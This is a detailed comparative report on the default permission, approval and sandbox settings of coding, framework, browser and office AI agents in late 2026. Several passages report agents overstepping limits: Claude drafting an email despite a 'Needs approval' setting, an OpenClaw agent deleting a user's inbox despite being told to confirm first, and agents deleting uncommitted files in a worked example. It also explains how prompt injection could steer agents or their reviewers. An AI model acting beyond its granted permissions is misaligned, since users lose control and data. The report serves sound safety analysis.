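The same permission rules can have different effects in different products. Suppose a user allows all `git` commands but adds an ask rule for `git push`, which uploads code to a server. Qwen Code and Qoder check ask rules before allow rules, as Claude Code does, so the agent has to ask before pushing. According to Tencent's documentation, CodeBuddy checks allow rules from the user's own settings before ask rules, so the push would run without asking. Such an allow rule also skips CodeBuddy's safety check for dangerous commands. A CodeBuddy user who wants an exception to a broad allow rule needs a deny rule.

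Downloaded projects raise a related problem because they can contain their own settings files. CodeBuddy doesn't let a project's allow rules skip the safety check until the user confirms that they trust the folder. Qoder's terminal version returns to its default mode in an untrusted folder. It also ignores a project's instructions to the automatic reviewer, since they could bias the reviewer towards approving something dangerous.

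Qwen Code's documented defaults appear to let a downloaded project choose the permission mode for the person who opens it. Folder trust is off by default, project settings override the user's settings, and a project can set YOLO as its starting mode. Claude Code is stricter and ignores any project setting that would start auto or bypass mode. Alibaba may have since added a similar check to Qwen Code, but turning folder trust on is the safer choice.

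Administrators' control also varies by product. Qoder lets an organisation disable bypass mode in its terminal version, along with its launch flags and keyboard shortcut. Qwen Code's system-wide settings file overrides user and project settings, but options typed at launch, including `--yolo`, override the system file. In CodeBuddy, a user's own settings generally take priority over the organisation's policy, but a deny rule from any source blocks the action. A company that uses CodeBuddy should therefore write its essential restrictions as deny rules.

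### Trae, office agents and phone agents

The evidence on ByteDance's coding agent, Trae, is second-hand. Verdent, which makes a rival product, writes that Trae's Auto-Run setting executes commands outside the sandbox and skips security checks, while file deletion has a separate control. Verdent recommends starting with manual approval. Its account suggests that Auto-Run is optional, but doesn't establish which setting is the default for new users.

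Tencent also makes WorkBuddy, a general office agent that organises folders, writes documents and runs scripts. Its permission guide describes two modes, Default Permissions and Full Access, and recommends the first for everyday work. Under Default Permissions, the agent works freely in the workspace and stops before high-risk operations. This is looser than the default in CodeBuddy, which asks about each edit, even though office workers are probably less able than programmers to undo a bad change.

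These findings concern rules about shell commands and project folders, so they shouldn't be extended to Zhipu's AutoGLM or ByteDance's phone assistant, which operate apps on a phone, or to Manus, a general agent that began in China. For those products, the important question is whether the agent returns control to the user before making a payment, logging in or messaging another person.

### Does national origin predict the defaults?

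The Chinese terminal agents ask for approval more often than the two leading American ones. Qwen Code, Kimi Code and CodeBuddy Code ask a person before an ordinary edit, while Claude Code and Codex do not in a typical new session. But the Chinese products give the agent more access than Codex, which runs it in a sandbox by default, and about as much as Claude Code.

Shared design explains these patterns better than nationality does. Qoder and CodeBuddy both use Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, and several of their mode names are nearly identical to Anthropic's. The Chinese makers may have kept Claude Code's older default on purpose, or they may adopt Anthropic's newer one in a few months, now that Qwen Code and Qoder have automatic reviewers.

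Alibaba's products also differ from one another about as much as Chinese products differ from American ones. Qoder's code editor installs packages without asking, while Qwen Code asks before changing any code. The sample includes too few companies, and their designs are too closely related, to show a national tendency in either direction.

The comparison is also limited because Moonshot and Tencent run separate sites for mainland China and the rest of the world, and a mainland edition could have different defaults. CodeBuddy's developer documentation shows the separate sites in Tencent's case. Official rules may also have influenced the defaults, but none of the permission guides from Alibaba, Moonshot or Tencent cites a Chinese law or standard as the reason for a default, so there is no good basis for attributing the extra prompts to regulators.

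## What do open-source agents and frameworks leave to the developer?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba choose what a new user's agent can do without asking. Finished open-source agents, such as OpenClaw and Cline, also come with their own defaults. Open-source frameworks, such as LangChain, are libraries for building agents, and they may leave the choice to the developer. Their defaults apply to the developer, and people who use the resulting program see an approval prompt only if the developer built one.

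### Five agents on first run

| Agent | What runs without asking | What it asks about | Sandbox for a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, November 2026 | Commands on the owner's computer, and messages to other chats | No ordinary commands | Off |
| OpenCode 2, November 2026 | Reading, editing and commands, inside or outside the project | Reading `.env` files | None |
| Aider, 2025 | Edits to files the user has added to the chat | Edits to other files, and shell commands | None |
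| Cline in VS Code, 2025 | Reading project files | File edits, and commands that the model marks as needing approval | None |
| OpenHands web interface, 2025 | Everything the agent does in its container | Nothing | Docker container |

The last three rows are older and may no longer be accurate.

Aider relies on undoing mistakes more than on preventing them. It edits files straight away and saves each change as a git commit, which the user can reverse. It asks before running shell commands, which can have effects that git cannot reverse. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, which compares the sandboxing in several coding agents, describes Aider's file writes and network access as unrestricted and calls this a documented limitation rather than an oversight.

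Cline relies partly on the model to decide which commands need the user's approval. The model marks each command it requests, and Cline has a setting that automatically runs those marked as not needing approval. This avoids approval prompts for harmless commands, but an attacker who controls the model through prompt injection could also control how it marks them.

By default, OpenHands' web interface runs the agent in a container and doesn't ask for approval, while its terminal version runs the agent directly on the user's computer and asks for approval. This division is sensible, but the container normally has internet access, so it protects the computer better than it protects any private data the user gives the agent.

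### OpenClaw checks who is asking more than what the agent does

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Its central program, the Gateway, passes messages to a model and carries out the model's tool calls on the same machine or on another device the owner has paired with it.

Suppose the owner asks OpenClaw to tidy a folder, and the model requests a command that deletes old files. Three settings determine what happens:

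1. The tool policy determines whether the agent has a tool for running commands at all. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, a deny rule always wins, and if the owner writes an allow list, the agent loses every tool that isn't on it.
2. The sandbox setting determines where the command runs. In version 2026.5.7, sandboxing was off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Docker*, so the command would run on the owner's real computer.
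3. The command policy determines whether anyone has to approve it. The default for the owner's computer is `full`, which has no list of permitted commands and no ordinary prompts, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*.

The deletion therefore goes ahead if the agent has the command tool. Denying the tools for writing and editing files would not stop it, because the tool policy matches tools by name and does not examine what a shell command does.

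OpenClaw (2026) introduced the `full` default in version 2026.4.2, in April, under the name "YOLO mode". The release notes list two changes to plugin settings as breaking but put the new command policy among the ordinary changes, so an owner who read only the breaking changes would have missed it.

An upgrade made another default more permissive. An agent with access to the messaging tool can now send messages from one chat service to another, for example from a web chat to a Discord channel. Owners who explicitly forbade this keep the restriction, but those who left the setting alone get the new default when they upgrade.

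OpenClaw's *Security* nevertheless states that the product "ships with conservative defaults". Its examples limit who can reach the agent. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and group chats must be on an allowlist. These defaults are useful against strangers but do much less against prompt injection, because the owner can ask the agent to read a hostile web page, and the resulting commands then come from a session that OpenClaw trusts.

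OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* describes a paired Mac that runs commands with no prompts as "expected behavior, not a bug", unless the owner needs something stricter. The same guide recommends removing four tools from any agent that handles untrusted content, including the tools for scheduling jobs and starting other agents, but the owner has to know about this advice and apply it.

For coding, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* also recommends a stricter mode than the default. This mode, `auto`, runs commands on an approved list and sends most others to an automatic reviewer. The reviewer can allow a low- or medium-risk command once, refuse it with a reason, or ask a person. After three refusals in a row on the Gateway, a person has to decide. The stricter `ask` mode sends every command that isn't on the list to a person.

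When an agent with full access proposes a lasting change to OpenClaw's own settings, such as installing a plugin, OpenClaw by default applies the change without asking if it is permitted, according to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*. A model cannot approve an increase in its own permissions this way. But explicitly choosing full access can still let the model make changes that run code on the computer, even if the owner has denied it the command tool. Setting `autoApproveChanges` to `false` restores human approval.

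It is unclear whether OpenClaw's patch tool can change files outside the workspace by default. The guide to session modes says it can unless the owner restricts it, but the guide to tool permissions says the restriction is on by default. An owner who cares about this boundary should set the restriction explicitly.

### Approvals that expire and approvals that last

When an owner does turn approval prompts on, OpenClaw records what each approval covers: the exact command, the folder and, where possible, the program and script the command would run. If a recorded script changes between approval and launch, OpenClaw refuses to run it. Without this check, someone could approve a harmless script and a different one could run.

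Since version 2026.8.1, "always allow" for a command has covered only that command with the same arguments in the same folder, which is much narrower than "don't ask again" in Claude Code. Older "always allow" approvals stopped working with the upgrade.

OpenClaw also lists the standing permissions of recurring automations and how often each has run. The owner can revoke these permissions, which makes the next run ask for approval again. Few products had anything similar in the spring. Of the 21 systems Wang and colleagues surveyed, they found that only OpenClaw and the administrator policy of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, supported any reduction of permissions that users had already granted. These controls do little for an owner who stays on the `full` default, since there are few approvals to narrow or revoke.

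OpenClaw can run other coding agents, and its policy then takes precedence over theirs. It starts Claude Code in that product's default permission mode but answers the permission requests itself, and it approves them all if the owner's policy is `full`. The owner therefore doesn't get the automatic review that a new Claude Code user gets in the terminal. For Codex, OpenClaw's `auto` setting typically selects the workspace sandbox and the automatic reviewer, even if the owner had configured Codex to run with neither.

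NVIDIA offers a stricter option, NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with a preset policy for files and network addresses. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists the services the agent can contact from the start, including GitHub, Telegram and the npm package registry. The operator must approve any other address. This would block an upload to an unfamiliar server, but private data could still leave through GitHub or Telegram.

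### OpenCode became more permissive in version 2

OpenCode is a coding agent that works with models from many companies. Each of its agents starts with the same short list of rules, which OpenCode's *Permissions* prints in full. The first rule allows every action. The others make OpenCode ask before it reads `.env` files, which often hold passwords, except example files. OpenCode is supposed to ask about any action that no rule matches, but this never happens under the starting rules because the first one matches everything.

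The defaults in OpenCode's version 1 guide were already permissive, and version 2 loosened all four settings below. Version 2.3.2 came out on 18 November, according to Releasebot's *opencode Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

| Situation | Version 1 | Version 2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads or edits a file outside the project | Asks | Allows |
| The agent reads a `.env` file | Refuses | Asks |
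| The agent repeats an identical call three times | Asks | Has no such check |
| The user answers "allow always" | Remembers it for the session | Remembers it for the project |

The `.env` rule covers OpenCode's file-reading tool. A shell command that prints the same file counts as a different action, and the first rule allows it. The planning agent has a similar gap. It cannot use the editing tool outside a folder for plans, but it can still run shell commands, which can change files.

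Custom helper agents use their own permissions rather than a subset of the permissions of the agent that started them. If a developer forbids edits only in the main agent's rules, a helper may still be able to edit. A restriction meant for every agent belongs in the global rules, and an organisation can add a separate policy that no project can override.

Version 1 also has an `--auto` option, which approves everything the rules don't deny. Like Kimi Code's `--auto`, it doesn't use a second model.

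OpenCode's *Security*, in a copy kept by a derived project, says that OpenCode has no sandbox and that its permission system is "a UX feature" to keep users aware of what the agent is doing. It recommends a container for isolation. It also says that OpenCode asks before executing commands and writing files, but this isn't true of the default rules in either version, so someone who read only this document would expect prompts that don't appear.

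### In a framework, a tool usually runs unless the developer marks it

A framework carries out the model's tool calls, but the developer supplies the tools, often as ordinary functions. In simplified form, an agent for an accounts department might look like this:

```
agent = Agent(tools = [
    look_up_invoice,
    send_payment,
    delete_customer(needs_approval = true)
])
```

The agent pauses before deleting a customer record but sends payments without pausing, because the developer didn't mark the payment tool as requiring approval. Nothing warns the developer about the omission, and nobody in the accounts department can see it. Users of a finished agent can at least look for a permissions menu, but this agent has none unless the developer adds one.

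The frameworks differ in what the developer has to mark. The table describes them as of late 2025 or early 2026.

| Framework | How a developer adds approval | If the developer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Adds human-in-the-loop middleware and lists the tools that need approval | Tools run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Marks a tool as needing approval, always or under a condition | Tools run |
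| Microsoft Agent Framework | Sets a tool's approval mode to "always require" | Tools run |
| CrewAI | Turns on human input for a task | The task finishes without review |
| Claude Agent SDK | Writes a function that answers permission requests | Calls that need approval do not run |

LangChain's middleware sits between the model and the tools and lets a person approve, reject or edit a tool call before it runs, for instance by correcting the amount of a payment. Tools that the developer hasn't listed run without approval, so a tool added later is unprotected until someone updates the list.

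After an agent completes a task, CrewAI's human input setting shows a person the result and asks for feedback before the agent moves on. The person can catch a badly written report this way, but if the task included sending an email, it will already have been sent. A developer who wants to stop the email has to put a check around the email tool.

Anthropic's framework, the Claude Agent SDK, includes a permission check by default, whereas the other frameworks require the developer to add one. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes modes and rules that decide what runs automatically, and a function named `canUseTool` that handles everything else. The developer writes that function and could make it approve every request, but removing the check this way takes a deliberate line of code.

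### A paused run has to survive the wait

A terminal agent can simply wait for a keystroke. An agent on a company's server may wait until Monday for a manager to answer, and the server may restart in the meantime. Frameworks therefore let the program save the run and stop:

```
result = run(agent, "Deal with the March invoices")
if result.waiting_for_approval:
    save(result.state)

# later, once a person has answered
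state = load_saved_state()
state.record(answer)
run(agent, state)
```

The saved state holds the conversation so far and the pending tool call. Once a person answers, the framework executes or rejects the call, and the run continues.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a run that needs approval ends early and returns a list of pending calls. The developer can turn the run's state into text, store it anywhere and load it later. Microsoft Agent Framework also returns the pending request to the developer's program, which has to show it to a person and send the answer back.

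LangGraph, the lower-level library under LangChain's agents, has an `interrupt` function that can pause a run at any point in the developer's code. A checkpointer saves the state under an identifier, and the developer resumes the run by supplying the same identifier and the person's answer. LangGraph then restarts the step that contained the pause from its beginning. If that step emails a customer and then asks for approval to issue a refund, the customer gets the email twice. The developer has to put such actions after the pause or in a separate step.

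Even when a program can save and resume a run, the developer still has to decide who can answer an approval request, what that person sees, and how long the answer stays valid, since a payment that was correct on Friday may be a duplicate by Monday. OpenClaw handles some of these problems. It cancels pending approvals when the owner stops the run, so a late approval cannot restart it, and it does not accept free-text replies such as "yes" as authorisation to change its settings. A developer who uses a framework has to design equivalent safeguards, which a basic tutorial example is unlikely to include.

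### The Model Context Protocol asks for consent but can't enforce it

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. The application that runs the agent, called the host, connects to programs called servers, which offer tools such as searching a calendar or querying a database. Only the host interacts with the user, so any approval prompt has to come from the host.

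The overview of the 2025 specification says that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool," but the lowercase "must" lacks the binding technical meaning that the specification gives to "MUST." The detailed section on tools says that there "SHOULD" always be a human in the loop who can deny a call, which is a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason. The specification also acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles.

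A host can therefore use MCP without asking about each call, and some do. OpenCode's first default rule covers MCP tools along with everything else, so a new user who connects a server gets no prompt when the agent uses it. Counting the connection itself as consent is a weak reading of "before invoking any tool", since a server can offer dozens of tools that the user may not have looked at.

MCP also lets a server label a tool as read-only or potentially destructive. If a label is missing, the specification's default is that the tool can change things and may destroy them. A host could use these labels to skip prompts for harmless tools, and Docker's *Permissions* describes something close to this. Docker's agent classifies a call as safe if the tool is labeled read-only, and the session's safety mode then determines what happens to calls that no rule covers.

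The developer who writes the server also writes its labels. A malicious developer can label a deletion tool as read-only, and an honest one can make a mistake or change the tool without updating the label. The specification therefore uses a capitalised "MUST" to require hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Someone has to decide whether to trust the server before its labels are useful.

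Even an accurate read-only label doesn't make a tool safe. A tool that only reads can fetch a private document, or a web page that contains a prompt injection. A search tool changes nothing on the user's computer, but the search terms can carry private information to an outside company.

Labels are more useful for adding prompts, as Codex does with the destructive label, than for removing them. A wrong destructive label leads to an unnecessary prompt, but if a host skips a prompt because of a false read-only label, the user may lose data without a chance to refuse.

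Saved approvals for MCP tools have a related weakness. When OpenClaw runs Codex, "Allow Always" can save a permission that lets one agent call one tool on one server with any arguments. A person who approves publishing one page this way has also approved publishing every later page. The permission identifies the tool by name, so it could still apply after the tool's behavior changes.

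## When do chat, browser and desktop agents ask first?

People who never open a terminal also use agents when they connect Claude or ChatGPT to their email, let an agent use websites for them, or give one access to a folder on their computer. By late 2026, browser agents usually stopped before making a payment or signing in to a site, but Claude and ChatGPT could make some changes in connected accounts without asking.

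### A click doesn't show what it will do

An agent can reach an email account through a connector, which gives the model named tools for a service such as Gmail. It can also open the email site in a browser and click. In simplified form, the last step of sending the same email might look like this:

```
Connector:  send_email(to = "landlord@example.com", text = "I am moving out in May.")
Browser:    click(x = 912, y = 644)
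```

A permission rule can stop a tool call when the tool's name shows what it does. But when an agent clicks on the screen, the call may give only the click's position. The button there could send an email, save it as a draft or delete it, so the product has to interpret the page before it can decide whether to ask the user. That usually takes a model, which can misread the page or be misled by a prompt injection.

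Mistakes by chat, browser and desktop agents are harder to undo than mistakes by coding agents. Git can restore a file after a bad edit, but once the recipient has read an email, the user can only send a follow-up.

Google's Chrome agent combines a fixed check with the model's judgement. According to 9to5Google, Chrome compares addresses with a list and requires confirmation before the agent opens certain banking and medical sites. The agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent may still click the wrong button or buy something without permission.

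An instruction typed by the user is an even weaker safeguard. Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw user who had told the agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete their inbox. The user couldn't stop the agent from their phone and had to run to their computer.

Some products therefore ask about a whole task, website or plan, which is easier to identify than a click. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can browse through Chrome or a remote browser, asks before each task that involves browsing, according to Google. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks before each new website. The older side panel of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, shows a plan with the sites Claude will visit and how it will approach the task. These requests are easy to understand, but each approval covers many actions. Permission to open an email site, for example, doesn't distinguish between reading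 a message and sending one.

### Which actions need confirmation

The table shows the documented defaults for personal accounts in late 2026, except that the evidence for Perplexity's Comet browser dates from November 2025. The Claude row applies to Auto mode with tools set to "Needs approval".

| Agent | Sending a message | Buying | Deleting | Entering a password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, connected apps | May ask or refuse | May ask or refuse | May ask or refuse | Not applicable |
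| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | Asks if the result could be hard to reverse | Asks | Asks if the result could be hard to reverse | The user types it into a secure form |
| Claude, connected accounts | Automatic reviewer decides | Automatic reviewer decides | Automatic reviewer decides | Not applicable |
| Claude in Chrome, Cowork side panel | Automatic reviewer decides | Refuses | Refuses permanent deletion | Asks before entering sensitive information |
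| Gemini in Chrome | Asks | The user completes the payment | Asks before changing the user's data | Asks before using saved passwords |
| Comet | Unclear | Asks | Unclear | Asks before signing in |

In this table, "asks" means that the maker intends the agent to ask first. In the cloud browser, for example, ChatGPT can ask before confirming a booking only if it detects that the click will confirm it.

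Google's list of actions that Gemini in Chrome should check with the user is among the broadest. The agent aims to get confirmation before submitting a web form or scheduling an event, and Google may require the user to take over to accept terms of service or create an account. Google's *The new era of browsing* also lists posting on social media as an action that should make the agent pause.

Anthropic relies more on refusal. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says Claude will not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete emails in any mode. Claude also needs explicit permission in every mode to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter sensitive information. But the guide also says that Skip, the extension's bypass mode, never pauses to ask, so it is unclear what happens when an agent in that mode has to enter sensitive information, such as a home address,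 in a form.

These rules can depend on whether the agent uses a browser or a connected service. Claude in Chrome refuses to delete an email permanently, but Anthropic lists no such ban for connectors, where a deletion tool may run once the automatic reviewer approves it. In ChatGPT Work, the agent chooses between a connected app and the cloud browser, which have different permission settings.

The evidence on Comet is mostly second-hand. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, from an Indian accountants' institute, describes a prompt asking users whether to browse themselves, let Comet browse once, or let it act automatically from then on. Comet still pauses for logins and purchases. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* supports this account. An unofficial copy of Perplexity's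 *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* adds that administrators can control the "Always Allow" option and make particular sites read-only. Making a site read-only is a firmer limit than requiring confirmation, because it doesn't depend on the agent judging which clicks are important.

### Five agents in May and June 2026

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) checked how five products behaved in practice, whereas makers' guides describe intended behavior. The products were the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), ChatGPT's ordinary chat, ChatGPT's agent mode (which gave the model a browser on a remote computer) and Codex.

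The two University of Washington researchers set up each product with a new account in a private browser window or an isolated virtual machine. They looked through the menus for permission settings, then granted a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account made for the experiment or to a local folder. They gave the agent tasks that needed this access, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them in a fresh session under each available setting. Finally, they revoked the access and checked whether the agent could still use it.

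In ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions* that ChatGPT asked them to confirm every update to a Notion page, which they approved every time.

Agent mode, by contrast, had no permission settings for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail there without the permission that ordinary chat needed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* does describe safeguards, including confirmations for high-impact actions, required supervision on certain sites, and a pause at login so that the user could take over. But OpenAI and the model determined when these applied, and users couldn't set a stricter policy.

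Claude created a Gmail draft without asking, even though the draft-writing tool was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that Claude's software had marked the call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

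Michael and Roesner concluded that an automatic reviewer was sometimes answering in the user's place. The log partly supports this. It shows that the software waived the approval but not why, and a fixed rule that treated drafts as harmless could have left the same entry. Claude's own explanation is weak evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason without access to a record of what the software around it did. A draft does little harm until someone sends it, and the paper gives no example of Claude sending an email after approval was waived. Still, a user who had chosen "Needs approval" had good reason to expect a prompt, and the only stricter setting was "Blocked".

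The researchers couldn't find a way to revoke access to a folder in Cowork. New sessions started without the access, but an old session still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, users could remove it permanently only through the operating system's controls, if it had any, or by uninstalling Cowork.

A walkthrough like this can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often. The researchers tried a few tasks with three models, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, and couldn't inspect the products' code. The makers have since changed most of the settings involved.

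### ChatGPT now asks about websites and less about apps

OpenAI has since replaced agent mode with ChatGPT Work, which it launched on 9 July (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). On the same day, it began retiring its separate browser, Atlas, which was scheduled to stop working on 9 August (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*).

ChatGPT Work also browses on a remote computer, but users now get a permission setting for websites. By default, the agent asks before it opens a new site, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The user can instead let a model review each address and stop only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Bookings, payments and other consequential actions have separate confirmations, and OpenAI documents no setting that changes how often these appear.

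In July, the cloud browser could use only public sites that needed no sign-in or payment, according to OpenAI. In August, it began to handle sites that require a login, Notebookcheck reported. The user types the password into a form that goes directly to the remote browser, so the model doesn't see it. Before the form appears, a second model checks for signs of phishing. This protects the password well, but the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. A person who signs in to compare electricity plans may leave the agent with access to that account for weeks.

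For connected apps, the finding that ChatGPT asks about every governed action is also out of date. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

- Always ask
- Allow read actions
- Allow low-risk actions
- Allow all actions, which is available only for some apps and accounts

OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* confirms that "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless something else overrides it. The option names have changed quickly. In July, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security and compliance for plugins and apps* listed options including "Important actions" and "Never ask".

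OpenAI doesn't define "low-risk" precisely. Its examples of actions that may need extra review include sending any message and creating, editing or deleting any file or record, which covers most of what an agent could change. A user can't tell from these examples whether ChatGPT will ask before moving a calendar appointment. With "Allow read actions", ChatGPT asks before every change, so its behavior is easier to predict.

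The permission setting matters more when a task runs unattended. OpenAI lets eligible users create tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, so a stranger can start the agent by sending an email. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. Tasks with broad permissions pause less often.

### Claude's apps move to automatic review

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This extended the switch to automatic review that it had made in Claude Code in August. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes the change as still rolling out. People who last chose Manual in a browser or app keep it there.

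Enterprise members still start in Manual, except in the Cowork side panel in Chrome, where Auto is already the default. Team owners can keep Manual as the starting mode or remove Auto, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

The mode works together with a separate permission for each connector tool:

| Tool permission | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without review, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
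| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the automatic reviewer flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

A user who set Gmail's sending tool to "Needs approval" in the spring and never chose a mode will still see that setting after the new default reaches their account, but Claude can then send an email without asking them. Michael and Roesner reported this behaviour as undisclosed. It is now documented, and it is the default for many users.

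Anthropic is gradually introducing "Always ask", the stricter option that Claude lacked in June. It covers only the selected tool, so Claude may still be able to get the same information through another one. Choosing "Always allow" later, even from a phone, cancels it. Anthropic writes that Claude "is built to ask", but this doesn't make clear whether software enforces the pause or Anthropic relies on the model to ask.

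A saved "Always allow" permission can also weaken Auto mode, because most tools with that permission skip the automatic reviewer. Someone who wants every email reviewed should therefore check for permissions saved months ago. Team and Enterprise organisations have some protection, because Anthropic by default ignores members' saved "Always allow" choices in Cowork for tools that can change data. A saved choice still applies only if the connector labels the tool as read-only. Most custom connectors have no such labels, so members may also have to approve harmless searches.

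Anthropic said in its October update that its published test data for the switch applied specifically to Claude Code, though it had used the findings to strengthen Auto mode elsewhere. A reviewer that recognises a destructive shell command may be worse at detecting an email addressed to the wrong person. The announcement gives no separate figures for office tasks.

Anthropic advises people to watch the agent closely, or consider switching back to Manual, when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. This is sensible, but such tasks make up much of what people want an office agent to do, and people still have to notice for themselves when a task has become risky.

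The automatic reviewer can also use the latest screenshot of the browser or computer to judge clicks, and Anthropic can keep a copy. A bank statement or private message that is on the screen can therefore end up in a safety record.

### Files and apps on the user's computer

Cowork now runs its code on Anthropic's servers by default on personal plans and reaches local files through the desktop app. It can read and write only in folders the user has connected, and it needs explicit permission to permanently delete a file. Anthropic points out that running the code on its servers doesn't limit what Claude can do with the files it can reach, so Claude can still overwrite a good spreadsheet.

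*Modes and Governance*, a set of third-party course notes from August, says Auto mode doesn't approve access to new folders by itself. Anthropic's guide confirms that Auto mode asks before deletion but doesn't mention a prompt for new folders. It also doesn't explain how to revoke access to a folder, so Michael and Roesner's finding may still hold. Users can delete an old task, which presumably removes that task's access.

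The ChatGPT desktop app starts in a mode called "Ask for approval", according to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese edition of its guide. This mode has the same limits as Codex's Auto preset, so despite its name, the agent asks only before using the internet or going outside the workspace. Automatic review and full access don't appear in the menu until the user enables them in the settings, and enabling them doesn't change existing chats. Someone who moves from Claude's apps to ChatGPT's may therefore go from having a model approve actions to approving them personally, without having chosen either setting.

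The app's built-in browser also asks before using a new website, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* says that an ordinary website approval in Enterprise workspaces can last for one response or a whole conversation, and that administrators decide whether members can save permanent approvals. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* shows where users can review their saved permissions for apps and websites and remove those they no longer need.

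## How do the defaults compare on the same task?

By default, most agents that work with files and commands read the project without asking. Beyond that, the defaults range from a prompt for every change to no prompts during ordinary work. The table covers interactive sessions for a user with no stored rules. "Reviewed" means a second model allows or blocks the action.

Most rows come from the makers' documentation. The Gemini CLI row relies mainly on wal.sh's *CLI Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison on a personal website, and the Cursor row relies mainly on the April survey by Wang and colleagues, so both rows are less certain.

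| Product and surface | Starting mode | File edits in the project | Commands | Commands that use the network | Sandbox | Who decides | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, terminal and VS Code | Auto | Run | Reviewed | Reviewed | Off | A second model | November 2026 |
| Codex, terminal and editor | Ask for approval | Run | Run | Ask | On | The user | June and September 2026 |
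| Gemini CLI, terminal | Default | Ask | Ask | Ask | Available; default unclear | The user | April 2026 |
| Cursor, code editor | Not stated | Run | Ask | Not stated | Available; default unclear | The user | April 2026 |
| Qwen Code 0.17.0, terminal | Default | Ask | Ask | Ask | Off | The user | 2026 |
| Qoder, terminal | Default | Ask | Ask | Ask | Not documented | The user | October 2026 |
| Kimi Code, terminal | Always Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Not documented | The user | November 2026 |
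| CodeBuddy Code, terminal | Default | Ask | Ask | Ask | Off | The user | Undated |
| OpenClaw, owner's computer | Full | Run | Run | Run | Off | Nobody | May and November 2026 |
| OpenCode 2, terminal | A rule that allows everything | Run | Run | Run | None | Nobody, except for reading `.env` files | November 2026 |
| Aider, terminal | Not stated | Run, for files added to the chat | Ask | Ask | None | The user | 2025 |

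Codex is the only product here with a documented sandbox that is on by default. Claude Code's sandbox has to be turned on and applies only to shell commands, so it doesn't give the same coverage. In a test of version 2.1.299 on a Mac, wal.sh found that a sandboxed command could not create a file in the user's home folder, but Claude Code's own file-writing tool created the same file.

### One task under four defaults

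Suppose a user clones a project from GitHub, opens an agent in the folder and asks it to fix a bug, tidy up and push a branch. The agent makes six tool calls. It reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests and installs a package the project already lists. Then, to tidy up, it deletes a folder called `exports`. The user made those files by hand and never committed them, so git can't restore them, and the request didn't mention them. Finally, the agent commits its fix and pushes the branch in a single command.

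The comparison assumes the user has already told each product to trust the folder. The table is based on the documented rules, so a real session could differ, especially where the outcome depends on the judgement of Claude Code's reviewer.

| Step | Kimi Code | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | Run | Run | Run | Run |
| Edit a source file | Asked about | Run | Run | Run |
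| Run the tests | Asked about | Run | Reviewed and allowed | Run |
| Install a listed package | Asked about | Asked about | Reviewed and allowed | Run |
| Delete `exports` | Asked about | Run | Reviewed and blocked | Run |
| Commit and push the branch | Asked about | Asked about | Reviewed and allowed | Run |
| **Interruptions** | **5** | **2** | **0** | **0** |

Codex prompts the user twice, but not before the most damaging step, which is deleting a folder. Its sandbox lets commands change files in the workspace, and OpenAI's guide lists no exception for deleting a folder there. Kimi Code prompts the user five times, and the fourth prompt is for the deletion, so whether the folder survives depends on the user reading that prompt.

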